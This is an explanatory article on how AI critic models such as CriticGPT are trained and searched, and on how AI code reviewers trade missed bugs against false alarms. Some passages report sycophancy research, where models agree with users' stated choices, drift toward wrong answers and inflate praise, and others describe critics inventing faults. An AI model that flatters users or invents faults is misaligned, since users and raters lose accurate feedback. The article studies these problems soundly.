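The team fitted the Elo ratings to all the comparisons at once with BFGS, a standard numerical optimisation method. They counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The ratings only compare critics with each other, so a critic can score far above the rest and still invent many faults.

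### How far contractors agree

A reward model can only learn a preference that contractors share to some extent. To see why, suppose that a fraction $p$ of them would prefer critique A to critique B. Averaged over their choices, the pairwise loss is smallest when

$$r_\theta(x,A)-r_\theta(x,B)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 95% of contractors prefer critique A to critique B, the best-fitting difference in reward is about 2.9. If only 60% do, the difference is about 0.4, so the critic's incentive to write A instead of B is about one-seventh as strong. At 60%, two contractors chosen at random would agree only 52% of the time.

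McAleese and colleagues measured agreement by finding pairs of critiques in their evaluation data that two contractors had both rated, and checking whether both contractors preferred the same critique, with ties broken at random. Contractors agreed much more about critique-bug inclusion (CBI), which is whether a critique caught the planted bug, than about nitpicks or comprehensiveness, probably because CBI is more objective. They often disagreed about overall quality, especially for low-rated ChatGPT answers without a bug description. They agreed significantly more on planted bugs that came with a description.

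This supports the idea that a reference bug makes ratings more consistent, but the planted bugs were also more severe on average than those that raters had caught in ChatGPT's own code. A severe bug may make it easier to choose between critiques even without a description of the bug. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two contractors who can't check a plausible claim may both accept it.

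Some disagreement between labellers is normal in RLHF. Those who ranked InstructGPT's outputs agreed about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for a complex task.

### Training without planted bugs

The critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without altered answers did much worse than those trained with them, both on planted bugs and on natural bugs that a rater had already caught. The result on natural bugs is more interesting, because a critic trained on planted bugs has an obvious advantage when tested on planted bugs.

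In this experiment, GPT-4 replaced the contractors in an automated version of the human evaluation, and the team presents no human ratings of these critics. Different things may influence a model's ratings than a person's, so the result is weaker evidence than the human comparisons elsewhere in the work. Still, the team describes the shortfall as severe, and a small bias in GPT-4's ratings probably wouldn't account for all of it.

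McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors' lower agreement without reference bugs led to a worse reward model and therefore a worse critic. That fits the calculation above, but they didn't test it separately. Leaving out the altered answers also removes every gold critique and leaves many answers with no serious fault. They claim the result only for their own compute budget.

A useful further experiment would be to train a critic on natural errors with written descriptions, like those in the Human Detected Bugs set. The contractors would know what to look for without anyone having planted the bugs. If that critic did as well as CriticGPT, the benefit would come from having described bugs, and planting would be a convenient way to get them.

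### Preferred critiques and useful ones

Even consistent ratings can reward critiques that aren't very useful, if people prefer them. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training critics, using five base models and five tasks, including code and mathematics. In the first, direct preference training, a language model chose the better critique from each pair, and the critic learned to favour critiques like the chosen ones. In the second, another model revised the answer several times using the critique, and the critic's reward was the share of revisions that a judge model preferred to the original answer.

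GPT-4 then compared the revised answers with the originals, on a scale where 100 means it always preferred the revision. Direct preference training changed the base models' scores by between -3 and +10 points, while rewarding successful revisions raised them by 8 to 15 points.

People also compared critiques of 200 answers and the resulting revisions. The table shows how often the critic rewarded for revisions won minus how often it lost, in percentage points, against each of three other critics.

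| Compared with | Lead on critiques | Lead on revisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same 8-billion-parameter model without critic training | 31.0 | 22.5 |
| The same model with direct preference training | 8.5 | 20.5 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model without critic training | 50.5 | 19.5 |

Judging by these leads, people liked the critiques from direct preference training much better than those from the two untrained models, but the revisions were about equally far behind in all three cases. Yu and colleagues found that the directly trained critic tended to write thorough analyses with vague suggestions and sometimes criticised the wrong thing.

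In this setting, unlike OpenAI's, a model chose the preferred critiques during training, without a known bug to guide it, and the critiques were for a model that had to rewrite the answer. CriticGPT's critiques are for people who have to grade the answer, and a thorough account of what is wrong may be enough for them, even if it is vague about how to fix it.

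## How training to critique differs from training to chat

Once a reward model can score critiques, the critic goes through much the same reinforcement learning as a chat model. But the critic is given another model's answer, which usually contains a fault, along with the request, and the reward model scores its account of what is wrong with that answer instead of a reply to the request.

### The two objectives

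McAleese and colleagues don't print the objective they used, but RLHF has a standard one, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a chat model $\pi$ that writes an answer $a$ to a question $q$, it is

$$J_{\text{chat}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q)}\big[r(q,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid q)\big)\Big]$$

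For a critic that writes a critique $c$ of a given answer, it becomes

$$J_{\text{critique}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,a),\;c\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q,a)}\big[r(q,a,c)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid q,a)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid q,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities for different texts have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how large the penalty for that movement is.

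In chat training, the policy writes the answer, so it can raise its reward by improving the answer or by making a bad one look better. In critic training, the answer comes from the dataset and the critic can't change it. A critique that doesn't mention a planted bug should usually score badly.

Because of the penalty, the trained model depends on the model it started from. Suppose the starting model writes one of two critiques of the moving-average function. One points out the indexing error, has a reward of 1.5 and appears 10% of the time. The other complains about type hints, has a reward of 0.1 and appears 90% of the time. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each critique's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. It writes the useful critique 31% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 65% of the time with $\beta=0.5$. A comparison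 between a critic and a chat model is therefore cleaner if both start from the same model.

### What OpenAI kept the same

McAleese and colleagues wanted to know how much critique training itself contributed, so they kept their procedure close to ChatGPT's.

| | ChatGPT | CriticGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting checkpoint | Shared | Shared |
| Data for the reward model | Comparisons of chat answers | All the critique comparisons, plus as much ChatGPT data as the compute budget allowed |
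| Requests during PPO | General assistant requests | Only requests for a critique |
| Compute for fine-tuning | More | Less |

CriticGPT and ChatGPT start from the same checkpoint, for their reward models as well as their policies, so CriticGPT isn't ChatGPT with further training. The team tuned the data mixture for the critic's reward model to improve its performance on held-out critique comparisons. They don't isolate the chat data's contribution, though ratings of ordinary answers may help a reward model recognise correct code.

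All the models wrote critiques from the same prompt. The team had adjusted it by hand so that ChatGPT would follow the required format as often as possible, so an unsuitable prompt is unlikely to explain why ChatGPT did worse than CriticGPT.

### CriticGPT against ChatGPT

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons on natural errors that a rater had already caught. McAleese and colleagues report a 69% confidence interval of 59.6% to 65.8%. A conventional 95% interval would be roughly 57% to 69%, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI attributes the preference partly to fewer nitpicks and fewer invented faults. The figure reflects search as well as training, because CriticGPT used Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) and the ChatGPT baseline did not.

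The team compared critique training, without search, with the simpler option of building a larger model. They trained GPT-4-family models of several sizes and tested them on planted bugs. Across these sizes, contractors preferred the critic to ChatGPT, and the critic missed fewer bugs. Larger chat models also missed fewer bugs than smaller ones. By extending that trend, the team estimated that a chat model would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match the critic.

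McAleese and colleagues call this estimate naive. It depends on a trend continuing, and it covers only planted bugs, the kind the critic trained on. The figure would presumably be smaller for natural errors, where the critic had less of an advantage over ChatGPT.

The critic without search could be less comprehensive than production ChatGPT on natural errors. McAleese and colleagues suggest this was because the critic was more conservative, so a larger share of its claims were right but it caught fewer faults, and because it had received less training compute. The lengths of the critiques fit the first explanation. When the team ran its search on both models, set for critiques of median length, ChatGPT produced about six comments and the critic about four.

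To account for the difference in compute, the team trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of the chat data, with a training duration and settings closer to the critic's. They chose the checkpoint that caught the most planted bugs in validation, which should have favoured this version. The critic without search still had higher precision and recall on natural errors. Much of the critic's shortfall in comprehensiveness therefore seems to come from the extra training that production ChatGPT had received.

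The comparison with the less-trained ChatGPT is the best evidence in the work that critique data makes a better critic than chat data does. But the critic had practised the task, seen many answers with known faults, and learned from a reward model fitted to ratings of critiques. ChatGPT had none of these advantages, and the comparison can't show which mattered most.

### Whether chat training makes poor critics

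In these results, more chat training went with better critiques. Production ChatGPT was a better critic than the less-trained version on both planted and natural errors, but it lacked practice at writing critiques.

In mathematics, the evidence is more mixed on whether learning to answer also teaches a model to judge answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models. One copy earned rewards for solving problems correctly, and the other for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. The team then had both copies judge solutions written by a different model.

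| Accuracy at judging solutions (%) | Before training | After training to answer | After training to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to answer barely improved the smallest model's judgement and made the middle one's worse. But it improved the largest model's judgement nearly as much as training to judge did, so the results don't establish that answering and judging are separate skills in general.

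Training on images did clearer damage to models' ability to judge responses. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, which averaged 61.3 on two benchmarks that test whether a model can pick the better of several responses. Four models that other developers had trained from it to answer visual questions scored between 32.3 and 59.8. When the team trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B to judge responses, its score rose to 68.1, but training it afterwards to answer questions lowered the score to 62.9. Reversing the order gave a score of 64.9 and better answers.

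Both experiments rewarded models for matching a known answer, not for winning human approval, and required only a verdict, so neither involved chat training in the ordinary sense. Still, the experiments make it unsafe to assume that getting better at a task makes a model better at criticising it.

### Feedback that pleases the author

Chat training may cause a different problem when users ask for feedback on their own work. A person who is proud of an essay may rate praise above an accurate list of its faults, and a model trained on such ratings could learn to praise. This tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear is usually called sycophancy, and the form that matters for critics is sycophantic feedback.

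*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) directly measures how positive models' critiques are, with lower scores being better. Scores ranged from 13.6 to 63.6 for critiques of arguments and from 10.7 to 50.0 for critiques of poems across the configurations compared. Some positive feedback is deserved, so a score above zero isn't proof of flattery, but the wide range suggests that the tone of a critique depends heavily on the model's training or set-up, not only on the quality of the poem.

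The largest recent measurement, Parikh's *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), tested whether 106 models would agree with a user's personal decisions. It used 20 choices between two defensible options, such as two names for a cat. The models could reply only yes or no, and the test presented each option in turn as the user's favourite to cancel out any preference the model had between them. When the user claimed to have settled on an option before asking whether it was better, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

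Parikh also tested four openly documented training pipelines at different stages and found that training after pretraining increased agreement with a stated preference in all four. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect grew from 19 to 42 points during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. This is fairly direct evidence that ordinary assistant training can strengthen the tendency, at least in these pipelines.

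Recent releases in five of six model families agreed less often when the user asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked neutrally. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more with the "right?" wording, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less. Yet the models that resisted "right?" still tended to agree with a plainly stated preference, and most models agreed more when the user wrote "maybe?" instead. Parikh argues that the resistance depends on the form of the question. A developer who tested only with "right?" could easily conclude that the problem had gone away.

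A question about cat names is limited evidence about code review, because both names are acceptable and agreeing with the user conceals no mistake. *Check My Work?* (2025) comes closer by using a simulated student who mentions possible answers to a question. The models shifted towards the answer the student mentioned, even when it was wrong. On one question, the same model chose B, C or D depending on how the student asked. More capable models shifted less.

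Flattery can take forms other than agreement, since a reviewer can name every fault in mediocre work and still call it brilliant. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) therefore uses a scale whose top score is only for feedback with specific praise that is proportionate to the work. A score of 3 is for mildly inflated praise that doesn't substantially distort the feedback.

Sycophancy towards authors probably doesn't explain why CriticGPT beat ChatGPT. ChatGPT had written the code in those tests, and the prompt asked for problems, so there was no human author to please. ChatGPT's critiques also contained too many nitpicks and invented faults, which sycophancy towards an author would make less likely. If a tendency to satisfy the request played any part, it may have led ChatGPT to supply complaints because the prompt asked for them.

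Critique training removes one source of flattery from the reward, because the contractor who rates the critiques broke the code on purpose and has no reason to want praise for it. But no author's feelings were at stake in CriticGPT's tests, so they don't show whether the critic would soften its comments for a user who wrote "I've worked on this for weeks." Parikh's results are a reason to test this with several different phrasings.

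### Whether learning to critique improves answers

Training a model to judge might improve its answers, even if training it to answer doesn't reliably teach it to judge. To spot a mistake in a proof, a model may have to work out the correct step, and it could use the same ability when writing a proof.

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, tested this by imitation, without reinforcement learning. They had GPT-4o critique answers of mixed quality to 50,000 questions, then trained models to predict each critique from the question and answer. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate the original answers, answers GPT-4o had checked, or answers GPT-4o had written. At test time, every model only answered questions.

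| Average on six mathematics benchmarks (%) | No further training | Best imitation of answers | Imitation of critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

The critiques were longer than the answers, so the models trained on them had more text to learn from, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2% when the team used only short critiques. The critiques didn't have to be very accurate either. In a sample of 50, about a fifth contained errors, such as rejecting a correct step or missing a wrong one. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from criticising as such. Models can pick up some of GPT-4o's mathematical knowledge from both its critiques and its full answers, but they may learn more from an explanation of a specific mistake.

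Reinforcement learning avoids that problem because the model writes its own critiques. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a model programming problems with candidate solutions and asked it to judge whether each solution was correct. The reward was 1 if the verdict matched the test results and 0 otherwise. In the rest of the training, the model wrote programs and was rewarded for the share of tests they passed. The researchers varied the proportion of critique tasks but kept the total amount of data the same.

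| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average score on coding benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| None | 44.8 |
| Writing programs only | 45.7 |
| 20% critique tasks | 47.2 |
| 50% critique tasks | 46.2 |
| Critique tasks only | 44.5 |

A small share of critique tasks helped, but a model trained only on critique ended slightly below where it had started. Ruan and colleagues suspect that too much judging makes a model less ready to produce complete solutions. The differences are small, and the team picked the best checkpoint using LiveCodeBench, one of the benchmarks in the average. Without that benchmark, the lead of the mixture with 20% critique tasks over program writing alone falls from 1.5 points to 1.2, so the choice of checkpoint explains little of the lead.

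Training on judgements alone gave a better result in the LLaVA-Critic-R1 experiment. The model trained on 40,000 pairs of responses to questions about images. It received most of its reward for choosing the response that people or GPT-based annotators had preferred, and the rest for reasoning before choosing. Wang and colleagues report a relative gain of 5.7% over the base model, with the average benchmark score rising from 54.3 to 57.4. The average includes the two judging benchmarks, but the gain is about the same without them.

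Part of this improvement has little to do with judging. In a control experiment, the team rewarded the model only for putting its reasoning before its answer in the required format, and this produced nearly half of the gain on image reasoning and on video reasoning. On general questions about images, the format reward lowered the average from 58.6 to 57.4, whereas full critic training raised it to 60.7. Comparing two descriptions of a picture apparently taught the model to look at pictures more carefully, as Wang and colleagues had supposed.

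The later self-verification experiments support the claim that learning to judge solutions can also teach a model to produce them. On six mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 21.7% after learning only to judge its own solutions and 20.2% after learning only to answer. The corresponding averages were 29.5% and 28.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 38.4% and 38.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The models trained to judge also wrote shorter solutions, using about a quarter as many tokens at 7 billion parameters.

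It is unclear why judging alone worked for Chen and colleagues but failed for Critique-Coder. Chen and colleagues' models judged their own solutions to mathematics problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Ruan and colleagues' model judged programs written by another model, and it had already learned to reason at length before the experiment. Writing a long program may also depend more on regular practice than reaching a numerical answer does.

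A generator can benefit from a critic without learning to criticise. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes training in which a generator answers, receives feedback from a verifier with fixed weights, and revises. The generator's first attempts improved, even with no verifier present, although the reward depended only on the final revision and the generator could have relied on the feedback to correct its mistakes.

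A model trained to judge may still be unable to check its own finished work reliably. Wang, Yue and Chen found that self-critique made results worse, because their models overlooked real errors and rejected correct solutions. Ruan and colleagues had Critique-Coder write ten programs for each problem and 64 critiques of each program. Submitting the program with the most favourable verdicts did not improve scores.

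LLaVA-Critic-R1 did better at choosing among its own answers. It generated 128 answers to each question and compared them in pairs until one was left. On MathVision, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures, this raised accuracy from 30.6% to 44.1%, while taking the most common answer gave only 32.9%. At least one of the 128 answers was correct 97.7% of the time, so the model often failed to select a correct answer when one was available. Comparing two answers may be easier than judging one by itself, and the model had trained on exactly that task. CriticGPT has to find faults in a single answer without another to compare it with.

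## Choosing between missed errors and false alarms

Throughout the CriticGPT project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented fault. Models that invented faults more often also caught more bugs, both planted and natural.

This would happen even with a perfectly calibrated critic. Suppose the critic finds four possible faults in a program, with 90%, 60%, 30% and 10% chances of being real. It can report only the most likely one or include less likely ones too.

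| Claims made | Expected real faults | Expected false claims | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 48% |

The fourth claim has a 10% chance of identifying a real fault and a 90% chance of being a false alarm. Whether it is worth including depends on who will read the critique and how much a missed bug would harm them.

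In RLHF, the contractors' overall ratings determine the balance between missed errors and false alarms without an explicit rule, and CriticGPT turned out conservative. A developer who wants a different balance can collect new ratings and train again, or adjust how the finished critic is used.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

OpenAI's search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), takes the cheaper route. It works with the quoted passages in a critique, which McAleese and colleagues call highlights. The search runs as follows:

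1. Add the marks that open a highlight to the critique, so that the critic has to quote some part of the answer and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Delete the marker that ends each critique, along with any last paragraph that has no highlight, and open a new highlight. Sample four continuations of each critique.
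4. Keep the best two again and extend them, until there have been four rounds of sampling.
5. Collect the critiques from all four rounds and choose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of highlights}$$

OpenAI calls $\lambda$ LENGTH_MODIFIER. Step 3 includes the deletion because CriticGPT tends to end with a general remark that the issues need fixing, and further comments would make little sense after it.

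The first round produces four critiques. Each of the other three rounds extends two critiques in four ways each, adding eight more, so the final choice is among $4+3\times 8=28$ candidates. With $n$ continuations per critique, $k$ survivors per round and $d$ rounds, the number of candidates is $n\,[k(d-1)+1]$.

Forcing the highlights matters because a conservative critic left to itself often stops early. Sampling 28 ordinary critiques would mostly give 28 short ones.

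To see what $\lambda$ does, suppose these three critiques are among the candidates for the moving-average function with the wrong index. The scores are invented.

| Critique | Highlights | Reward-model score | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.2 | Total, λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The wrong index only | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| The wrong index and two true but small points | 3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
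| All of these, a complaint about a variable name, and a false claim that the function crashes when `k` equals the list's length | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

The shortest critique wins with $\lambda=0$, the middle one with 0.2, and the longest, which includes a false claim, with 0.5. Each additional highlight adds $\lambda$ to a critique's score, so a longer critique wins only if its reward drops by less than $\lambda$ per added highlight. Going from one highlight to three lowers the reward by 0.3, or 0.15 per highlight, so the middle critique overtakes the shortest once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.15. The longest overtakes the middle one at 0.35.

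The modifier has no effect until step 5, because the earlier rounds select on the reward-model score alone. The same 28 critiques can therefore be used for every setting of the modifier.

A value such as 0.2 is meaningful only in this example, because the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. McAleese and colleagues chose four values of $\lambda$ that corresponded to the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the critique lengths seen in the search. For CriticGPT, these gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights. The published CriticGPT results use the 50th percentile unless the team says otherwise.

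### What the search achieved

On natural bugs that a rater had already caught, the settings among the four that gave more comprehensive critiques also gave more spurious claims. Search generally improved the critic on both planted and natural bugs, so the benefit wasn't limited to the kind of error the critic had trained on.

The team then ran the same search on ChatGPT, using the critics' reward model to choose among its critiques. The critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. A search can only select from what the model writes, and even at its briefest setting ChatGPT averaged four highlights, as many as CriticGPT at the median. A good reward model evidently could not replace training the critic. Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better tradeoff between missed errors and false alarms than models alone.

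The same reward model trains the critic and picks its critiques, which is a weakness of the search. If the reward model gives high scores to a certain kind of false claim, the search has no independent way to reject it.

McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which point on the curve is best for RLHF. To find out, they would have to set the critic at each point, have contractors rate ChatGPT's answers with its help, train a separate chat model on each set of ratings, and compare the results. They considered this prohibitively expensive. The outcome is hard to guess because missed bugs can leave faulty answers with high ratings, and convincing false alarms can lead contractors to mark down correct ones. The team didn't measure which does more harm to the model trained on the ratings.

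### The value of a comment

OpenAI had to choose a balance between missed errors and false alarms when it began offering code review as a product. In September 2025 it released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, trained specifically to review code. Unlike CriticGPT, which was given only a question and a short answer, the new reviewer compares the stated purpose of a change with the code, follows dependencies through the whole repository, and runs the code and its tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025).

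Maja Trębacz, who had proposed FSBS, is the first author of *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes the new reviewer. She and her colleagues write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was unsuitable for practical use. They don't say whether people planted errors or rated critiques to train the new reviewer, so its performance isn't evidence for or against those parts of the CriticGPT method.

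They put precision first, and accepted somewhat lower recall in return. Their argument is that developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, and a bypassed tool catches nothing. They want comments that maximise

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{human verification}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

$C_{\text{saved}}$ is what the developer saves by learning of a real fault. The developer pays the verification cost whether the comment is right or wrong, and the false-alarm cost only if it is wrong. Writing $p$ for the probability that the comment is right, and $S$, $V$ and $F$ for the three costs, the comment is worth making when

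$$pS-V-(1-p)F>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a real bug would cost an hour, the threshold is $15/70$, or about 21%. Changing only the time saved gives:

| Time saved if the fault is real | Chance of being right needed to pay |
| --- | --- |
| 10 hours | 2.5% |
| 60 minutes | 21% |
| 30 minutes | 38% |
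| 15 minutes | 60% |
| 5 minutes | Never pays |

In the last row, even a comment that is certain to be correct only breaks even, because checking it takes as much time as it saves. A correct comment can have negative value if checking it takes more time than it saves. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

With these values, though, the formula doesn't require high precision. A reviewer following it would report an hour-long bug that was probably not there, and a serious security hole that was very unlikely to be real. OpenAI's preference for precision makes sense only if a false alarm does far more harm than wasting ten minutes. It may, if each one makes developers less inclined to read the next comment. *CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for review agents, warns that a low ratio of useful comments to noise can tire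 developers until they abandon the tool. If the lost trust is worth an hour, the threshold for reporting an hour-long bug rises from 21% to $65/120$, or 54%.

Checking can also take much longer than five minutes. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalls dismissing comments on her old code, then studying it for an hour and finding that the reviewer was right. If checking a comment takes an hour and a correct one saves an hour, checking never saves time overall.

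The formula also does not penalise a reviewer for staying silent. A reviewer that comments only when fairly sure will pass some faulty code without comment, so the more it favours precision, the less reassuring a clean review should be. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Separate checkers for training and for people

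OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automated checks it uses to train its code-writing models. Trębacz and colleagues want these checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even though this makes them over-sensitive. No developer spends time on the comments, so $V$ is close to zero, and no developer loses trust after a false alarm. If $V$ is 0 and $F$ is 2 minutes, the threshold for an hour-long bug falls to about 3%.

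A check used in training can also have extra details of the task, so it can test whether the code follows the instructions exactly. But a reviewer of real code often has an incomplete specification and has to infer what the developer meant. Code that violates the literal request may be deliberate.

Using one checker both to review code for people and to train a code-writing model could make it worse for both purposes. Trębacz and colleagues worry that a model trained too hard against such a checker would learn overcautious or stylised habits that score well with it but annoy developers. They therefore treat reviewing for people as a separate task within Codex's training, though they still monitor how well the reviewer grades Codex's own code.

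CriticGPT's critiques were meant to improve training data, which favours recall, but a contractor had to read and check every claim, which favours precision. This is one reason to doubt that the balance chosen for Codex would also suit critics that assist RLHF.

### Setting the balance by instruction

Codex users can set the balance with written instructions, so it needs no equivalent of $\lambda$. Trębacz and colleagues tried instructions that ranged from reporting only critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, and these moved the model along a precision-recall curve much as $\lambda$ had moved CriticGPT. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex by default flags only issues in the two highest priority classes on GitHub. A team can add its own guidelines in a file called AGENTS.md.

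Changing a model's instructions only trades missed errors against false alarms, and reducing both took more information and training. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines, and dedicated training improved the results further. Experienced engineers judged the comments, which were on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Trębacz says that even these engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they didn't maintain the code.

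More computation also helped, mostly by improving calibration and reducing false alarms. The team tested the reviewer with different computation budgets on issues from OpenAI's own code that people had already confirmed. It still found a large share of the severe issues when it used a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code. Cutting the budget reduced recall more on code written by Codex than on code written by people. As with OpenAI's Human Detected Bugs, the test set contained no issues that people had missed.

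*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, July 2026) describes a test of repository rules written for the reviewer. One rule protects the name of an internal notification that other software depends on, a dependency the reviewer could not see from a one-line renaming. Codex's recall, the share of required findings it made, was 98% with the rules and 58.3% in the baseline. Srikanth's team also tested whether the reviewer left clean changes alone, which it calls restraint, but the post gives no figure. The post warns that broad instructions easily create noise, and recommends small sets of rules that apply only to the relevant code and describe a safe alternative.

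### How often developers act on the comments

Developers normally submit a change as a pull request, which others can review before it joins the shared code. By October 2025, Codex was reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as OpenAI's own. Trębacz and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Comments that authors addressed with a code change | 52.7% |
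| The same, for pull requests written by people | 53% |
| The same, for pull requests written entirely by Codex | 46% |
| Codex-written pull requests that received a comment | 36% |
| Reactions to comments that were positive | Over 80% |

OpenAI reported these figures for its own product, and the 52.7% doesn't measure precision. Developers may accept a doubtful suggestion because it is harmless, especially when Codex can make the edit, or leave a real bug for later. Reactions come only from people who chose to leave one. The lower figure for Codex-written code could mean that more of those comments were wrong, or that people take less care over code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues conclude only that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex-written and human-written code.

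Even when the comment was right, a code change doesn't show that the author fixed the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should accept only positive quantities. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the author blocks negative numbers but still lets zero through. In the paper's artificial revision histories, a rule that treated a comment as resolved once the lines it referred to had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. The histories were built to contain such cases, so the figure doesn't measure how common they are in practice.

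Comments that get no reply are also hard to interpret. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied more than 54,000 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on open-source Python projects. Of the 15,652 that remained unresolved, only 1,056 received any reply. When developers gave a reason, they most often said that the suggestion was incorrect or that the code was that way on purpose. The second reason supports OpenAI's point about intent, since a reviewer can describe the code accurately and still be wrong to complain.

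### Other reviewers in 2026

Anthropic's code reviewer, released in March 2026, aims for both depth and precision by spending more time and money on each review. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, then check the findings to remove false positives and rank the rest by severity. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, because engineers can ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

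OpenAI added a similar check to Codex Security, a tool that searches repositories for vulnerabilities and, where possible, tests each finding in an isolated environment before showing it. During the trial, false positives fell by more than 50% and findings with overstated severity by more than 90%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the final rates are unknown. Maintainers of open-source projects had told the company that their problem was too many low-quality reports, not too few.

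Outside tests show that code reviewers can differ widely in precision. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which introduces a competing tool, Claude Code's highest recall was 28.9%. At that setting it made 4,580 comments on 200 pull requests, about 23 each, with a precision of only 7.2%. Codex had a precision of 27.8%. The new tool did best overall, but this was its developers' own test, and such tests usually favor the developers' tool.

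The largest comparison is by Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*. They collected reviews from public GitHub projects and used a language model to match each suggestion with what the developer did next. Precision here is the share of suggestions that developers acted on, and recall is the share of the issues developers fixed that the tool had raised. To combine the two, they use

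$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. A $\beta$ below 1 favours precision and a $\beta$ above 1 favours recall. Changing $\beta$ alters the ranking so much that 10 of the 15 tools appear in the top five on at least one measure.

Codex came fifth for precision, at 66.1%, and was outside the top five on every other measure. The fifth-highest $F_{0.5}$ score was 57.3%, so Codex's recall can't have been above about 37%. CodeRabbit had the highest recall, 49.9%, and its other scores imply a precision of about 55%. Cubic Dev AI did better than Codex on both measures, with a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 46.6%, which suggests that Codex's low recall wasn't simply the result of trading recall for precision.

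Each tool reviewed the projects of teams that had chosen it, so the comparison was not controlled. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for nine differences between projects and found a similar ranking for precision. Two of the researchers work for companies whose products are in the comparison or compete with those that are, and staff at Cubic and CodeRabbit gave feedback on the benchmark's design.

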